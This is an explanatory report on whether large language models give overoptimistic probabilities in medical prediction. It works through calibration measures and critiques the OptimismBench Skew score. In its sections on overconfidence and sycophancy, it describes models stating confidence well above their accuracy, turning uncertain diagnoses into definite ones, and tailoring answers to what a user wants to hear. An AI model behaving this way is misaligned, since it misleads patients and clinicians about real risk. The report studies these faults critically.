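# Overoptimism in large language model inferences and its effect on medical predictions

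## What makes a prediction overoptimistic

Overoptimism is a systematic tendency to give good outcomes a higher probability, or bad outcomes a lower one, than the facts support. A surgeon who tells every patient that one in a hundred people die of an operation, when five in a hundred do, is overoptimistic even if he sounds gloomy. Patients now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are built on large language models, whether a treatment will help. Researchers have tested the models on harder questions, such as how likely a patient is to die before discharge, walk again after a stroke, or live another year. People may act on the answers, and a patient who needs a hospital bed could be sent home because a model underestimated the risk. Researchers disagree about whether the models are overoptimistic, partly because they use the word "optimism" for several different faults.

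### How a language model produces a probability

A language model uses the words so far to compute how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* explains that the numbers used in this calculation come from training on enormous collections of text. To write an answer, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

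A language model can produce a medical probability in two ways. A user can ask how likely it is that a patient has sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and the model writes a percentage as it would any other text. Or a researcher can pose the question with fixed answers, A for yes and B for no, and read off the probabilities the model assigned to the two letters. Neither figure is necessarily the patient's risk of sepsis. The written percentage may not match how often such patients have sepsis, and the letter's probability measures how likely that letter is to come next in the text.

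Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested both methods on the records of 660 hospital patients, using two open models of the time, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. The predictions were zero-shot, meaning that the models were given no worked examples or training on the task. Physicians who reviewed the charts had found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an irregular heartbeat in 16% and heart failure in 11%. These percentages are base rates, the frequency of each condition in the whole group. The probabilities read off from the letters showed almost no relation to the base rates and always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%. A figure near 33% is too low for sepsis and three times too high for heart failure. On average, neither method ranked sick patients above well ones more reliably than a coin toss would, and a conventional statistical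 classifier trained on the same records did better on all three conditions. Newer models may well do better too, but a stronger model does not by itself close the gap between the probability of a word and the probability of a disease, because that gap comes from the method.

Many answers describe a side effect as "rare" or a recovery as "common" without giving a number. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, note that patients differ widely in how they read such terms. The same sentence can be too hopeful for one reader and about right for another, so the definitions below apply only to numbers.

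### Optimism in people and in models

Psychologists had studied optimism in people for decades before anyone looked for it in software. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein had 258 college students compare their own chances of 42 life events with their classmates' chances. Overall, the students rated their chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones, which cannot be true of a whole class. Sharot's *The optimism bias* (2011) describes how people also underestimate their chances of divorce, a car accident or cancer, and expect to live longer than objective measures warrant.

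Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) dispute this finding in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*. They argue that people with no bias can look optimistic on the usual scale, which runs from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Suppose that 6% of people will get lung cancer and that everyone knows whether they will. The 6% circle +3, and the other 94% circle −1 (slightly less likely). The average answer is 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76, which a psychologist would read as optimism although nobody has made a mistake. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for this artefact and related ones, and found no remaining optimism.

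That objection applies to comparisons with the average person. *Taking stock of unrealistic optimism* distinguishes four types of unrealistic optimism and replies that the criticisms mainly concern one of them, the comparative type measured across a group. Absolute optimism doesn't involve a comparison with the average person. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* defines it as an estimate that is too favourable against an objective standard, such as the actual odds of winning a lottery.

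Only the absolute sense of overoptimism is useful for a language model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) adapted the self-comparison to 20 models, with questions about an abstract person and about the model itself. But a model cannot fall ill, and a hospital patient is neither the model nor an abstract person, so the comparison does not fit medical predictions. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) adapts the human concept in a form that applies more widely, by examining whether a model's probabilities systematically favour good outcomes over bad ones.

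The definition includes the word "systematically" because a single outcome can't show that a model is overoptimistic. If a model gives a patient a 90% chance of survival and the patient dies, the 90% may still have been right, since one in ten such patients should die. Only a series of predictions can show a consistent error in one direction, whether optimistic or pessimistic. The definition describes a pattern in the model's numbers and doesn't require the model to have anything like hope.

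### Calibration, discrimination and signed error

The tools for finding such a pattern come from medical statistics, where researchers have long built formulas to estimate a patient's risk. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe the two qualities that matter in these formulas. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so that 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the event. Discrimination is the ability to give higher predictions to patients who have the event than to those who do not.

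The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It can be computed by pairing every patient who had the event with every patient who did not, then finding the share of pairs in which the patient with the event had the higher predicted risk, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

A formula can rank patients well by risk and still give badly wrong estimates of that risk. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of two British formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which an earlier study had compared on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients marginally better than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35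 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

The simplest check for bias in one direction is the signed error, which is the average predicted value minus the average observed value. If a model predicts an average risk of death of 12% and 20% of patients die, the signed error is −8 percentage points. A negative error is optimistic when the predicted event is death, but a positive error is optimistic when the event is a live birth after in vitro fertilisation. Van Calster and colleagues warn that overestimating the chance of a live birth gives false hope to couples who are already under strain.

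Studies of language models more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the predictions into groups, takes the absolute difference between predicted and observed frequency in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. Because the differences are absolute, the ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. Cho and Koshiyama point out that a model with an ECE of 5 could be uniformly optimistic, uniformly pessimistic or neither.

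### Tilt and overconfidence

Overconfidence is being surer of an answer than its accuracy warrants, whether the answer is good or bad news. It is easily confused with optimism, but an invented example shows the difference. Two models judge the same 100 patients, of whom 50 will die. The flat model gives every patient a 35% risk of death. The split model gives a 5% risk to 50 patients, of whom 20 die, and a 95% risk to the other 50, of whom 30 die.

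| Predictions | Patients | Predicted risk of death | Observed deaths | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat model, everyone | 100 | 35% | 50% | −15 points |
| Split model, low-risk half | 50 | 5% | 40% | −35 points |
| Split model, high-risk half | 50 | 95% | 60% | +35 points |
| Split model, everyone | 100 | 50% on average | 50% | 0 |

The flat model is optimistic by 15 points, but it isn't overconfident, because 35% is a hedged prediction. The split model is very overconfident, but it is neither optimistic nor pessimistic overall, because it predicts exactly as many deaths as occur. Its ECE is 35 points, compared with 15 for the flat model, so anyone who chose between them on ECE would pick the optimistic model without learning that it was optimistic. The split model is better at discrimination, with an AUC of 0.6. The flat model's AUC is 0.5 because it gives every patient the same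 risk and so can't rank them.

The split model has no tilt across all 100 patients taken together, but 20 of the 50 patients it put at 5% died. Those 20 received false reassurance, meaning a low-risk prediction followed by the bad outcome. An overconfident model can falsely reassure many patients even when its average prediction matches the overall rate exactly.

Statisticians can measure the two faults separately by fitting a line that relates predicted to observed risk on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of the event divided by the chance of its absence). The intercept of the line shows the tilt and should be 0. Van Calster and colleagues read a negative intercept as overestimated risk and a positive one as underestimated risk. The slope shows the spread and should be 1. A lower slope means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. The flat model has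 an intercept of about +0.6 and no slope, because all its predictions are the same. The split model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of about 0.14. Real formulas can have both faults. One that Van Calster and colleagues discuss, for narrowed heart arteries, was too pessimistic and too extreme when researchers tried it on patients in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63.

Most research on the confidence of medical language models concerns overconfidence, and its results do not carry over to optimism. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood et al., 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Each model picked an answer and reported its confidence, and the study measured overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct answers. GPT-4o reported 91% confidence and got 78% right, a gap of 13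 points. Mistral-7B reported 99% confidence and got half right. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, reporting 81% confidence and getting 83% right. All five models are now well behind current ones, so how the gap is calculated matters more than its size.

Although the study's subtitle refers to "missing clinical information", the researchers removed no patient facts from the questions. In one part, they added warnings to complete questions. In the strongest warning, they told the model that the information might be insufficient and that it should answer cautiously if uncertain. Confidence barely changed, with GPT-4o's falling by about one point. The researchers count this as a failure, but that is debatable, because the questions were as answerable as before and accuracy barely changed either. In the other part, they replaced the correct answer with the option "Insufficient information to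 determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. This is better evidence of overoptimism, because every other choice was wrong and GPT-4o's average confidence was still 86%.

This kind of overconfidence is not in itself optimistic or pessimistic. If a model is 95% sure of the wrong artery in an anatomy question, its error doesn't make any patient's outlook seem better or worse. A wrong diagnosis may be milder or more serious than the right one, but Tahermazandarani and colleagues did not record which. Using their experiment to test for optimism would require labeling every wrong option as better or worse for the patient and then counting which kind the models chose more often.

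The confidence a model reports can differ widely from the probability it assigns to its answer, which matters for any study that asks a model for a number. When the right answer was deleted, Llama-3 reported 97% confidence on average, but the probability it assigned to its chosen letter averaged 28%, hardly more than a blind guess among four options. A claim about how sure a model is therefore has to specify whether it rests on reported confidence or assigned probability.

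Overconfidence also appears in prose. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested how three models handle diagnostic uncertainty when they summarise or revise clinical documents. Of the uncertain statements that the models kept, they made roughly two in five definite. The same error can make a patient's outlook seem worse, as when "possible metastasis" becomes "metastasis", or better, as when "probably benign" becomes "benign".

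### Sycophancy, thresholds and a statistician's word

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user or say what the user wants to hear. People often want good news, so a sycophantic model often gives it, but its answers depend on the user rather than the facts of the case. A frightened patient who writes that he is surely dying might get a higher risk estimate from a sycophantic model than a cheerful patient with the same test results. An overoptimistic model gives both patients the same estimate, which is too low. To tell sycophancy from overoptimism, a researcher has to keep the case fixed and vary the person. Cho and Koshiyama did a version of this with two models, presenting the same scenario as being about "a person", "you" or "your friend". The estimates changed by less than two points. Sycophancy toward the particular user is therefore an unlikely explanation for the optimistic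 tilt they found, though training could still have taught the models to be encouraging to everybody.

A decision threshold that is set too high can also look like optimism. The threshold is the probability at which a clinician or a system acts. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis and 30 of them have it. The prediction is exactly right, but if the hospital's software raises an alarm only above 50%, it will miss all 30 cases because of its threshold.

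A yes-or-no verdict depends on both the model's estimate and its threshold for saying yes. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test in which models judge whether research proposals are sound, calls lenient verdicts "optimism bias". Under a standard prompt, one of its models rejected 19% of the weak proposals and passed 93% of the good ones. Under a harsher prompt, the same model rejected 89% of the weak ones and passed 17% of the good ones. If a judge passed proposals at random, these two percentages would add up to about 100. The model's add up to 112 and 106, so it could barely tell good proposals from bad under either prompt. The harsher wording mostly changed its threshold for passing them, and probably didn't make it much more pessimistic about the science.

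Finally, papers on medical prediction often use "optimism" in a statistical sense, to mean the amount by which a model scores better on the data used to build it than on new patients. If a model has an AUC of 0.85 on its training data and 0.75 on new patients, its optimism is 0.10. This usually results from overfitting, in which the model has fitted chance patterns in the original data along with real ones. Van Calster and colleagues report that an overfitted model ranks new patients less accurately and gives them risk estimates that are too extreme, which this report calls overconfidence. A model that predicts far too many deaths can still have high optimism in the statistical sense, because the term refers to the model's performance rather than the patient's prognosis.

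### Hard cases

The definition works smoothly for a question like "will this patient be alive in 30 days?" Other medical questions put more strain on it.

A prediction can be overoptimistic even when the result is already settled. A model might give a 70% probability that a drug beat placebo in a completed trial, when the drug does not work. Whether this is overoptimistic depends on the information in the prompt. If the prompt described only the trial's design, the 70% should be compared with how often trials of that kind succeed. If 40% of them do, 70% is too high for such trials in general, but this one failure doesn't prove it. If the prompt included the results, and they plainly showed no benefit, the probability should be near zero and 70% is far too high. Predicting that a drug made a difference is also not always optimistic. In a trial testing whether a painkiller causes heart attacks,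 the good outcome is no difference.

Overoptimism is harder to identify in diagnosis, because overestimating the probability of a treatable disease can be optimistic or pessimistic, depending on the alternative. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, a 2023 comparison, a language model put the probability of pneumonia before testing at 72% in a case where the reference range was 25% to 42%. Clinicians also overestimated it, with a median of 80%. The model's estimate looks pessimistic if the alternative is having nothing wrong. But if a shadow on a chest X-ray is either pneumonia or lung cancer, the same overestimate is optimistic, because antibiotics can cure pneumonia.

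Even survival can be ambiguous, because a count of patients alive at 30 days includes those in a permanent coma, and many people would not call that a good outcome.

So "favourable" has a meaning only after the people doing the measuring have fixed several things, preferably before they see the predictions, since a flexible definition will find a tilt in almost anything:

- The outcome and its date, such as death within 30 days of admission.
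- Which alternative is better, and for whom. A high estimate of a drug's benefit is good news for its maker in any case; for a patient it is good news only if true.
- The patients to average over. The split model has no tilt across all 100 patients and a tilt of 35 points in each half.
- The information in the prompt, because "what the facts support" can only mean the facts available.
- The standard of comparison. Observed deaths are the best one. A panel's estimate, like the reference range for pneumonia, is weaker, because the panel may have a tilt of its own. And for a great many questions that people put to chatbots, nobody has recorded the outcome at all.

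## Testing for optimism without knowing the outcome

Checking a prediction against what happened to the patient takes time and requires good records, which often don't exist. Several research groups have therefore looked for tests that use only the model's own answers. Most of these tests rely on the rule that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. If a model gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving the next 30 days and, when asked separately, a 45% chance of dying in that time, at least one answer is wrong.

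*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested whether the probabilities GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to 175 pairs of opposite forecasting questions added up to 100%. It recorded how far each total was from 100%, but not whether it was too high or too low. In OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama also recorded the direction of the error and interpreted it as optimism or pessimism.

### How OptimismBench works

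OptimismBench has 60 short scenarios, ten in each of six domains: academic life, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a university student preparing for a final exam has been to most of the classes and gone over the material, but is still unsure about some topics. The model reads the scenario and estimates the probability that the student passes. Separately, it reads the same scenario and estimates the probability that the student does not pass. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 100 with a sentence or two of reasoning. The instructions tell the model to judge as an outside observer, regardless of whether the outcome would be good or bad.

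Cho and Koshiyama wrote the scenarios so that reasonable estimates would fall between 20% and 80% and no model could calculate the answer. They put both questions to 16 models, five or ten times each, and combined the answers into a score they call Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the answer about failure. If a model gives the student a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing, the second answer implies a 50% chance of passing, so Skew is 60 − 50 = +10. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

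By this measure, 14 of the 16 models are optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 scores +10.0. The two pessimistic models are Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7. The margins of error are about two or three points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the scores. Newer versions have replaced most of these models.

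The scores are also stable. In the models that Cho and Koshiyama retested, scores kept the same sign when they reworded the general instructions or changed the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Across 17 models and six languages, scores varied nearly five times as much between models as between languages. Post-training or a single added sentence of good or bad news can change a model's answers, and a warning about optimism lowered GPT-5.4's estimates, but its score stayed positive. So Skew measures a repeatable property of a model, although these checks can't show that the property is optimism.

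Two choices affect the size of the scores. Cho and Koshiyama left out answers of exactly 50, which they treat as refusals, though including them changes no score by more than 1.3 points. While building the benchmark, they also flagged scenarios in which the two answers missed 100 by more than 20 points on average, and reviewed the wording. This is a sensible way to catch badly matched questions, but it selects scenarios by the same quantity the benchmark reports, so the average Skew depends partly on which scenarios passed the review.

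### Stated base rates and health questions

As a control, Cho and Koshiyama used 15 items with a known probability, such as the chance of drawing a heart from a pack of cards or of getting into a programme that accepts 25% of applicants. All the models gave the correct figure, and the average offset was 0.00. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the distortion appears only when a model has to construct a probability for itself. The result fits that conclusion, but the control is easy, because a model needs only to copy a number and subtract it from 100. A clinical question usually falls between items with a known probability and items where the model must construct one. For example, the prompt may include the death rate for pneumonia, but not the death rate for an 80-year-old with pneumonia and failing kidneys.

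The models' scores differed most on the health items, from +19.9 for GPT-5.4-mini to −10.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These items are about whether someone will keep up an exercise routine, drink less soda, meditate or go to bed on time. None involves a patient or a disease, so the scores are weak evidence of how the same models would judge a case of sepsis.

Cho and Koshiyama also misread a 30-percentage-point gap in Skew between two models as a gap in their answers to a single question, "will this person maintain their exercise routine?" Skew combines the answers to two questions, so the gap is in their sum. If it is evenly split, the models differ by about 15 points on each question.

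### What Skew measures

The trouble with Skew becomes clear once the brackets are removed:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping the two answers now leaves the score unchanged. A model that answers 70 for success and 50 for failure scores +20, and so does one that answers 50 for success and 70 for failure, although the second model's answers are pessimistic.

This matters because a high number in the benchmark's answers about failure means bad news, as a worked example in the appendix shows. GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. Cho and Koshiyama compute 72 − (100 − 20) = −8 and call the response pessimistic. Yet the first answer gives the student a 72% chance of passing, and the second implies an 80% chance.

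The example that opens Cho and Koshiyama's paper has the same problem. A model rates a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. Cho and Koshiyama correctly say that the missing 15 points expose a distortion, but the Skew is −15, so the model would be classified as pessimistic on their benchmark even though its estimate for success is more than four times its estimate for failure.

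The method adds two errors when it should subtract one from the other. Let p be the true chance of success, as a percentage. The error on the first question is P(success) − p, and the error on the second is P(failure) − (100 − p). Adding them cancels p and leaves Skew, which is why the test works without knowing the outcome. But a positive error is optimistic on the first question and pessimistic on the second. Measuring optimism therefore means subtracting the second error from the first, and p does not cancel in that calculation.

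The subtraction leads to a balanced estimate, which is the average of the model's answer about success and the chance of success implied by its answer about failure. The model's tilt is the balanced estimate minus p, the true chance of success. The table applies this to four pairs of answers, assuming p is 50%.

| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Label under OptimismBench | Balanced estimate | Actual tilt |
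|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | +20 | Optimistic | 60 | +10 |
| 50 | 70 | +20 | Optimistic | 40 | −10 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | None | 80 | +30 |
| 70 | 15 | −15 | Pessimistic | 77.5 | +27.5 |

The model that gives estimates of 80 and 20 is the most optimistic of the four, but its Skew is zero. A model that raises its estimate for every good outcome by 30 points and lowers its estimate for every bad one by 30 points will always pass the test.

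### The two halves of the score

Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise the problem. They split Skew into a good-side component, the average P(success) minus 50, and a bad-side component, the average P(failure) minus 50. They define "classical optimism" as a positive good side with a negative bad side, and pessimism as the reverse. The model is overclaiming if both are positive and underclaiming if both are negative. They published the components for six models, from a pilot with five runs. The table converts these back to average answers and adds the balanced estimate, which they do not report.

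| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Balanced estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

None of the six models shows classical optimism. GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 and Gemini Flash 3 overclaim, and Cho and Koshiyama attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to "joint inflation rather than directional optimism". Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 rate failure as more likely than success. They are therefore pessimistic by the paper's definition, but the main results list both as optimistic.

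In the main results, the six models' skew spans 21 points, but their balanced estimates span only five. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was labelled pessimistic, has about the same balanced estimate as Haiku and Pro, which were both labelled optimistic. The pilot was small and has no published margins of error for the components, so differences of a point or two mean little. But it does not support the idea that most models are optimistic and Claude Sonnet is pessimistic.

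Judging the components against 50 has a further weakness, because 50 is only the middle of the scale. Cho and Koshiyama call Sonnet's answers about failure "near-accurate" because they average 48.9, and conclude that the model underestimates opportunities. But the scenarios are invented, so nobody knows how often the students pass or the shops make a profit. If 43% of the scenarios turned out well, Sonnet's answers about success would be right on average, but its answers about failure would be about eight points too low, which is an optimistic error.

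Skew measures optimism under one condition, which is that the model's answers about failure are accurate. Any excess must then come from its answers about success, and Skew equals the amount by which the model overestimates success. Cho and Koshiyama's wording often implies that this condition holds, but their data can't test it because the true rates are unknown. In their caveats, which are more careful than their headline, they describe Skew as a measure of internal consistency and advise readers to compare models with each other instead of treating the scores as distance from the truth.

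The safest reading of a positive Skew is that a model's answer depends on which outcome the question names. On average, GPT-5.4-mini gives a 57% chance of success when asked about success, but its answers imply a 44% chance when it is asked about failure. If it treated medical questions the same way, a patient who asked "Will I recover?" would get better news than one with the same illness who asked "Will I fail to recover?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the opposite effect, so the second patient would get the better news. This sensitivity to wording is a fault and could matter in a consultation, but it isn't necessarily optimism.

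A habit of answering yes could produce the same pattern. Psychologists call this habit acquiescence in people, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that it has an effect of around 10% in surveys. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models for fixed answer habits, using 14,320 yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". One example is whether someone who is probably going to a party might be there. They scored each model separately on the questions where yes was correct and those where no was correct, then kept the lower score. Only nine models beat random guessing. Most models favoured one answer regardless of the logic, and which answer they favoured varied by model.

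If a similar habit affects numerical answers, a model that leans towards yes will give high probabilities for both success and failure, and a model that leans towards no will give low ones for both. The first would have a positive Skew and the second a negative one, even though neither is optimistic or pessimistic. Hasan and colleagues did not ask for numbers, so this remains a rival explanation that nobody has tested on OptimismBench. Asking paired questions adds a push towards yes to Skew twice, while a push towards good news cancels out. The pairing therefore mixes acquiescence into the measure, although Cho and Koshiyama say it separates their effect from acquiescence.

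### Opportunities, risks and recommendations

Cho and Koshiyama also piloted two other tasks with seven models and ten scenarios, scoring them with the same formula. In the salience task, models rated how significant the opportunities and the risks were, each from 0 to 100. All seven had positive scores, from +16.2 to +42.3. In the recommendation task, they rated how strongly they would recommend taking an action and not taking it. Six had negative scores, from −13.2 to −69.6, and Mistral Large scored +5.5. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models attend more to opportunities than to risks but become cautious when making recommendations.

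The reversal is good evidence that a score from one kind of question does not carry over to another. But the explanation has the same algebraic problem, because the two ratings in the salience task need not add up to 100. A risky operation can offer a large benefit and a serious danger at once. Qwen3-Next-80B's score of +42.3 means that its two ratings averaged about 71, and it would get the same score with that average even if it rated every risk above every opportunity. The paper also describes this task in two ways: in one place the models rate opportunities and risks, and in another they list three factors and label each as positive, negative or neutral.

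The recommendation scores don't show caution either. A cautious model would rate acting low and waiting high, say 10 and 90, and its Skew would be zero. Llama 3.3-70B had a Skew of −69.6, so it rated both options low, with an average of about 15 out of 100. A model that did this in a clinic would be unhelpful, because it would advise against both having surgery and going without it.

### Comparing a model with itself and with people

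Before OptimismBench, Malberg and colleagues tried the self-comparison described in the previous section, which also needs no outcomes. They used management situations, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether to begin a late-stage drug trial. The model estimated how likely a good or bad event was for the abstract person and for itself, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. GPT-4o averaged 0.14, about what it would score by giving itself a 70% chance of success and the other person 60%. Optimism was one of the weaker of the 30 biases in the study.

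This test compares two answers that are allowed to differ, so it avoids the symmetry problem in Skew. But it misses any error that is the same size in both answers. For example, a model that gives every manager, including itself, a 95% chance of success scores zero.

Human judgments can also serve as the standard. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) built 210 everyday inferences by splitting each of 105 items from an older set of commonsense questions in two. One pairs the premise "The tire on my bike was flat" with the conclusion "I pumped air into the tire". Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each conclusion was, from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, rated each one 30 times. The human ratings were reliable. When new groups rated a sample of the items, their average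 ratings correlated with the originals at 0.97 or higher.

The models agreed with people about conclusions that were very likely or very unlikely, but differed on those in between. The models rarely gave the middling ratings that people often chose. The models' repeated answers also varied less than the answers of different people. On a sample of 30 items, telling the models to reason for longer made no significant difference.

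These results concern how extreme the models' judgments are. Kamath and colleagues did not label the conclusions as good or bad news, so the results can't show whether the models are more hopeful than people. Someone could add these labels to the existing data. In one of the paper's examples, a drought leads to dead crops, which is clearly bad news. A model would look optimistic if it rated such outcomes lower than people do and good outcomes higher. This test would still compare the models with human opinion rather than with recorded outcomes.

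Extreme judgments could matter in medicine even when Skew is zero. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of survival for patients whose true chance is 70%, and a 10% chance for patients whose true chance is 30%. The first group would get false hope, and the second would get a prognosis that is too pessimistic. But the model's probabilities of survival and death could add up to 100% for every patient, so Skew would be zero.

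### What consistency can say about patients

A model can pass a consistency test and still be badly wrong. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a fair coin judged to have a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails. The probabilities add up to 100%, but both are wrong. A model that gave every patient a 50% chance of dying would also pass, even on a ward where 5% die.

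*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more consistent models tend to be more accurate, using models of that time and real events that had since been settled. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. On questions from prediction markets, models that answered opposite questions less consistently also tended to forecast less accurately, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.67 between the Brier score and two measures of inconsistency. On questions written from news articles, the relationship was weaker and reversed, with correlations of −0.36 and −0.13. Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate.

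Newer models are better at giving opposite answers probabilities that add up to 100%. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on problems with calculable answers. Each model's probabilities for all the possible answers to a question typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%. Yet on the main problems their estimates were wrong by an average of 0.34 to 0.73 on the log-odds scale, or about 8 to 18 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Some of this error comes from turning words such as "usually" into numbers. Scores near zero on OptimismBench would not be evidence that these models had stopped being optimistic.

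The main test in that study is harder to pass. The model estimates the probability of an event, then answers questions that break the event into cases. In a medical version, the model might estimate a patient's risk of death, the chance that the patient has an infection, and the risk of death with and without the infection. If the chance of infection is 40%, and the risk of death is 50% with it and 10% without it, the overall risk must be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%, so a direct answer of 35% would reveal a mistake.

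In all seven models, larger gaps between the direct answer and the figure built up from the cases went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash points out that part of this link is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A hospital could still use such gaps to pick out predictions that need a second look, but it would not know which way to correct them. Across all the problems, the built-up figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer less than half the time. The direct answers tended to be higher than the built-up figures in some models and lower in others.

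Asking both questions together can also remove an inconsistency. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) tested this on dice problems with Gemma, an open model from Google. When one prompt included both an event and its opposite, and the model reasoned before answering, its two probabilities almost always added up to 100% and were more accurate than when it answered separately. The improvement in accuracy was easy to confirm because dice have known odds. With a patient's prognosis, a doctor could confirm only that the two probabilities added up to 100%, not that they were more accurate.

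These checks can find only part of a model's error. For a group of patients, the squared errors in the model's average answers about survival and death always add up to half the square of Skew plus twice the square of the tilt. Replacing the two answers with the balanced estimate is worth doing because it removes the Skew term whatever the true survival rate is, but it leaves the tilt unchanged.

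Balanced estimates can show which of two models is more optimistic about the same patients, even before anyone knows the outcomes. The model with the higher balanced estimate of survival is more optimistic, but it may also be more accurate.

Suppose that 20 of 100 patients on a ward will die. One model's estimates average 90% for survival and 10% for death, which is consistent. Another's average 85% and 25%, which add up to 110%, so it would count as optimistic on OptimismBench. Yet its balanced estimate of the risk of death is 20%, which is correct, while the consistent model predicts half as many deaths as will occur.

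## Comparing predicted deaths with actual deaths

Researchers can measure how optimistic or pessimistic a model is by comparing its average predicted risk of death with the share of patients who died. Several recent studies have made this comparison or a similar one. Most find that models predict too many deaths, although the mostly optimistic labels on OptimismBench would suggest too few. But the usual ways of reporting such results often obscure the direction of the error, and a count of patients "predicted to die" can suggest a bias even when the predicted probabilities have none.

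### Three measures of tilt

For deaths, a positive signed error means the prediction was pessimistic. Medical researchers also use the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of deaths that occurred divided by the number predicted. The number predicted is the sum of the patients' predicted risks, so if ten patients each have a 20% risk, two deaths are expected. A ratio above 1 means the predictions were optimistic, because more patients died than predicted, and a ratio below 1 means they were pessimistic.

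Surgeons' formulas for estimating the risk of an operation can predict too many deaths or too few, even for the same patients. *Predicting the Unpredictable* compared several formulas on patients having surgery for gynaecological cancer, seven of whom (1.7%) died within 30 days. One formula, POSSUM, predicted 45.5 deaths, so the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was about 0.15. Two others, SORT and NSQIP, predicted too few. The ratio is also unstable when there are so few deaths. The study's own formula predicted 5.8 deaths, for a ratio of 1.20, but one fewer death would have lowered it to 1.03.

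The ratio and the signed error can give different impressions of the same predictions. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* tested EuroSCORE II, a formula for predicting deaths after heart surgery, at a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level. The table adds signed errors to the paper's results.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Average prediction | Observed deaths | Signed error | Observed-to-expected ratio |
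|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 733 | 1.3% | 3.1% | −1.8 points | 2.48 |
| 2% to 5% | 530 | 3.0% | 8.1% | −5.1 points | 2.67 |
| 5% to 10% | 162 | 6.9% | 19.1% | −12.2 points | 2.79 |
| 10% or more | 61 | 16.8% | 32.8% | −16.0 points | 1.96 |

The formula was overoptimistic in every group. The problem looks trivial for low-risk patients and serious for high-risk ones when measured by the signed error. But it is about as bad for both when measured by the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, which was roughly two or more. A low-risk patient deciding on an optional operation would want to know that the real risk was more than double the stated one, even though the difference is under two percentage points.

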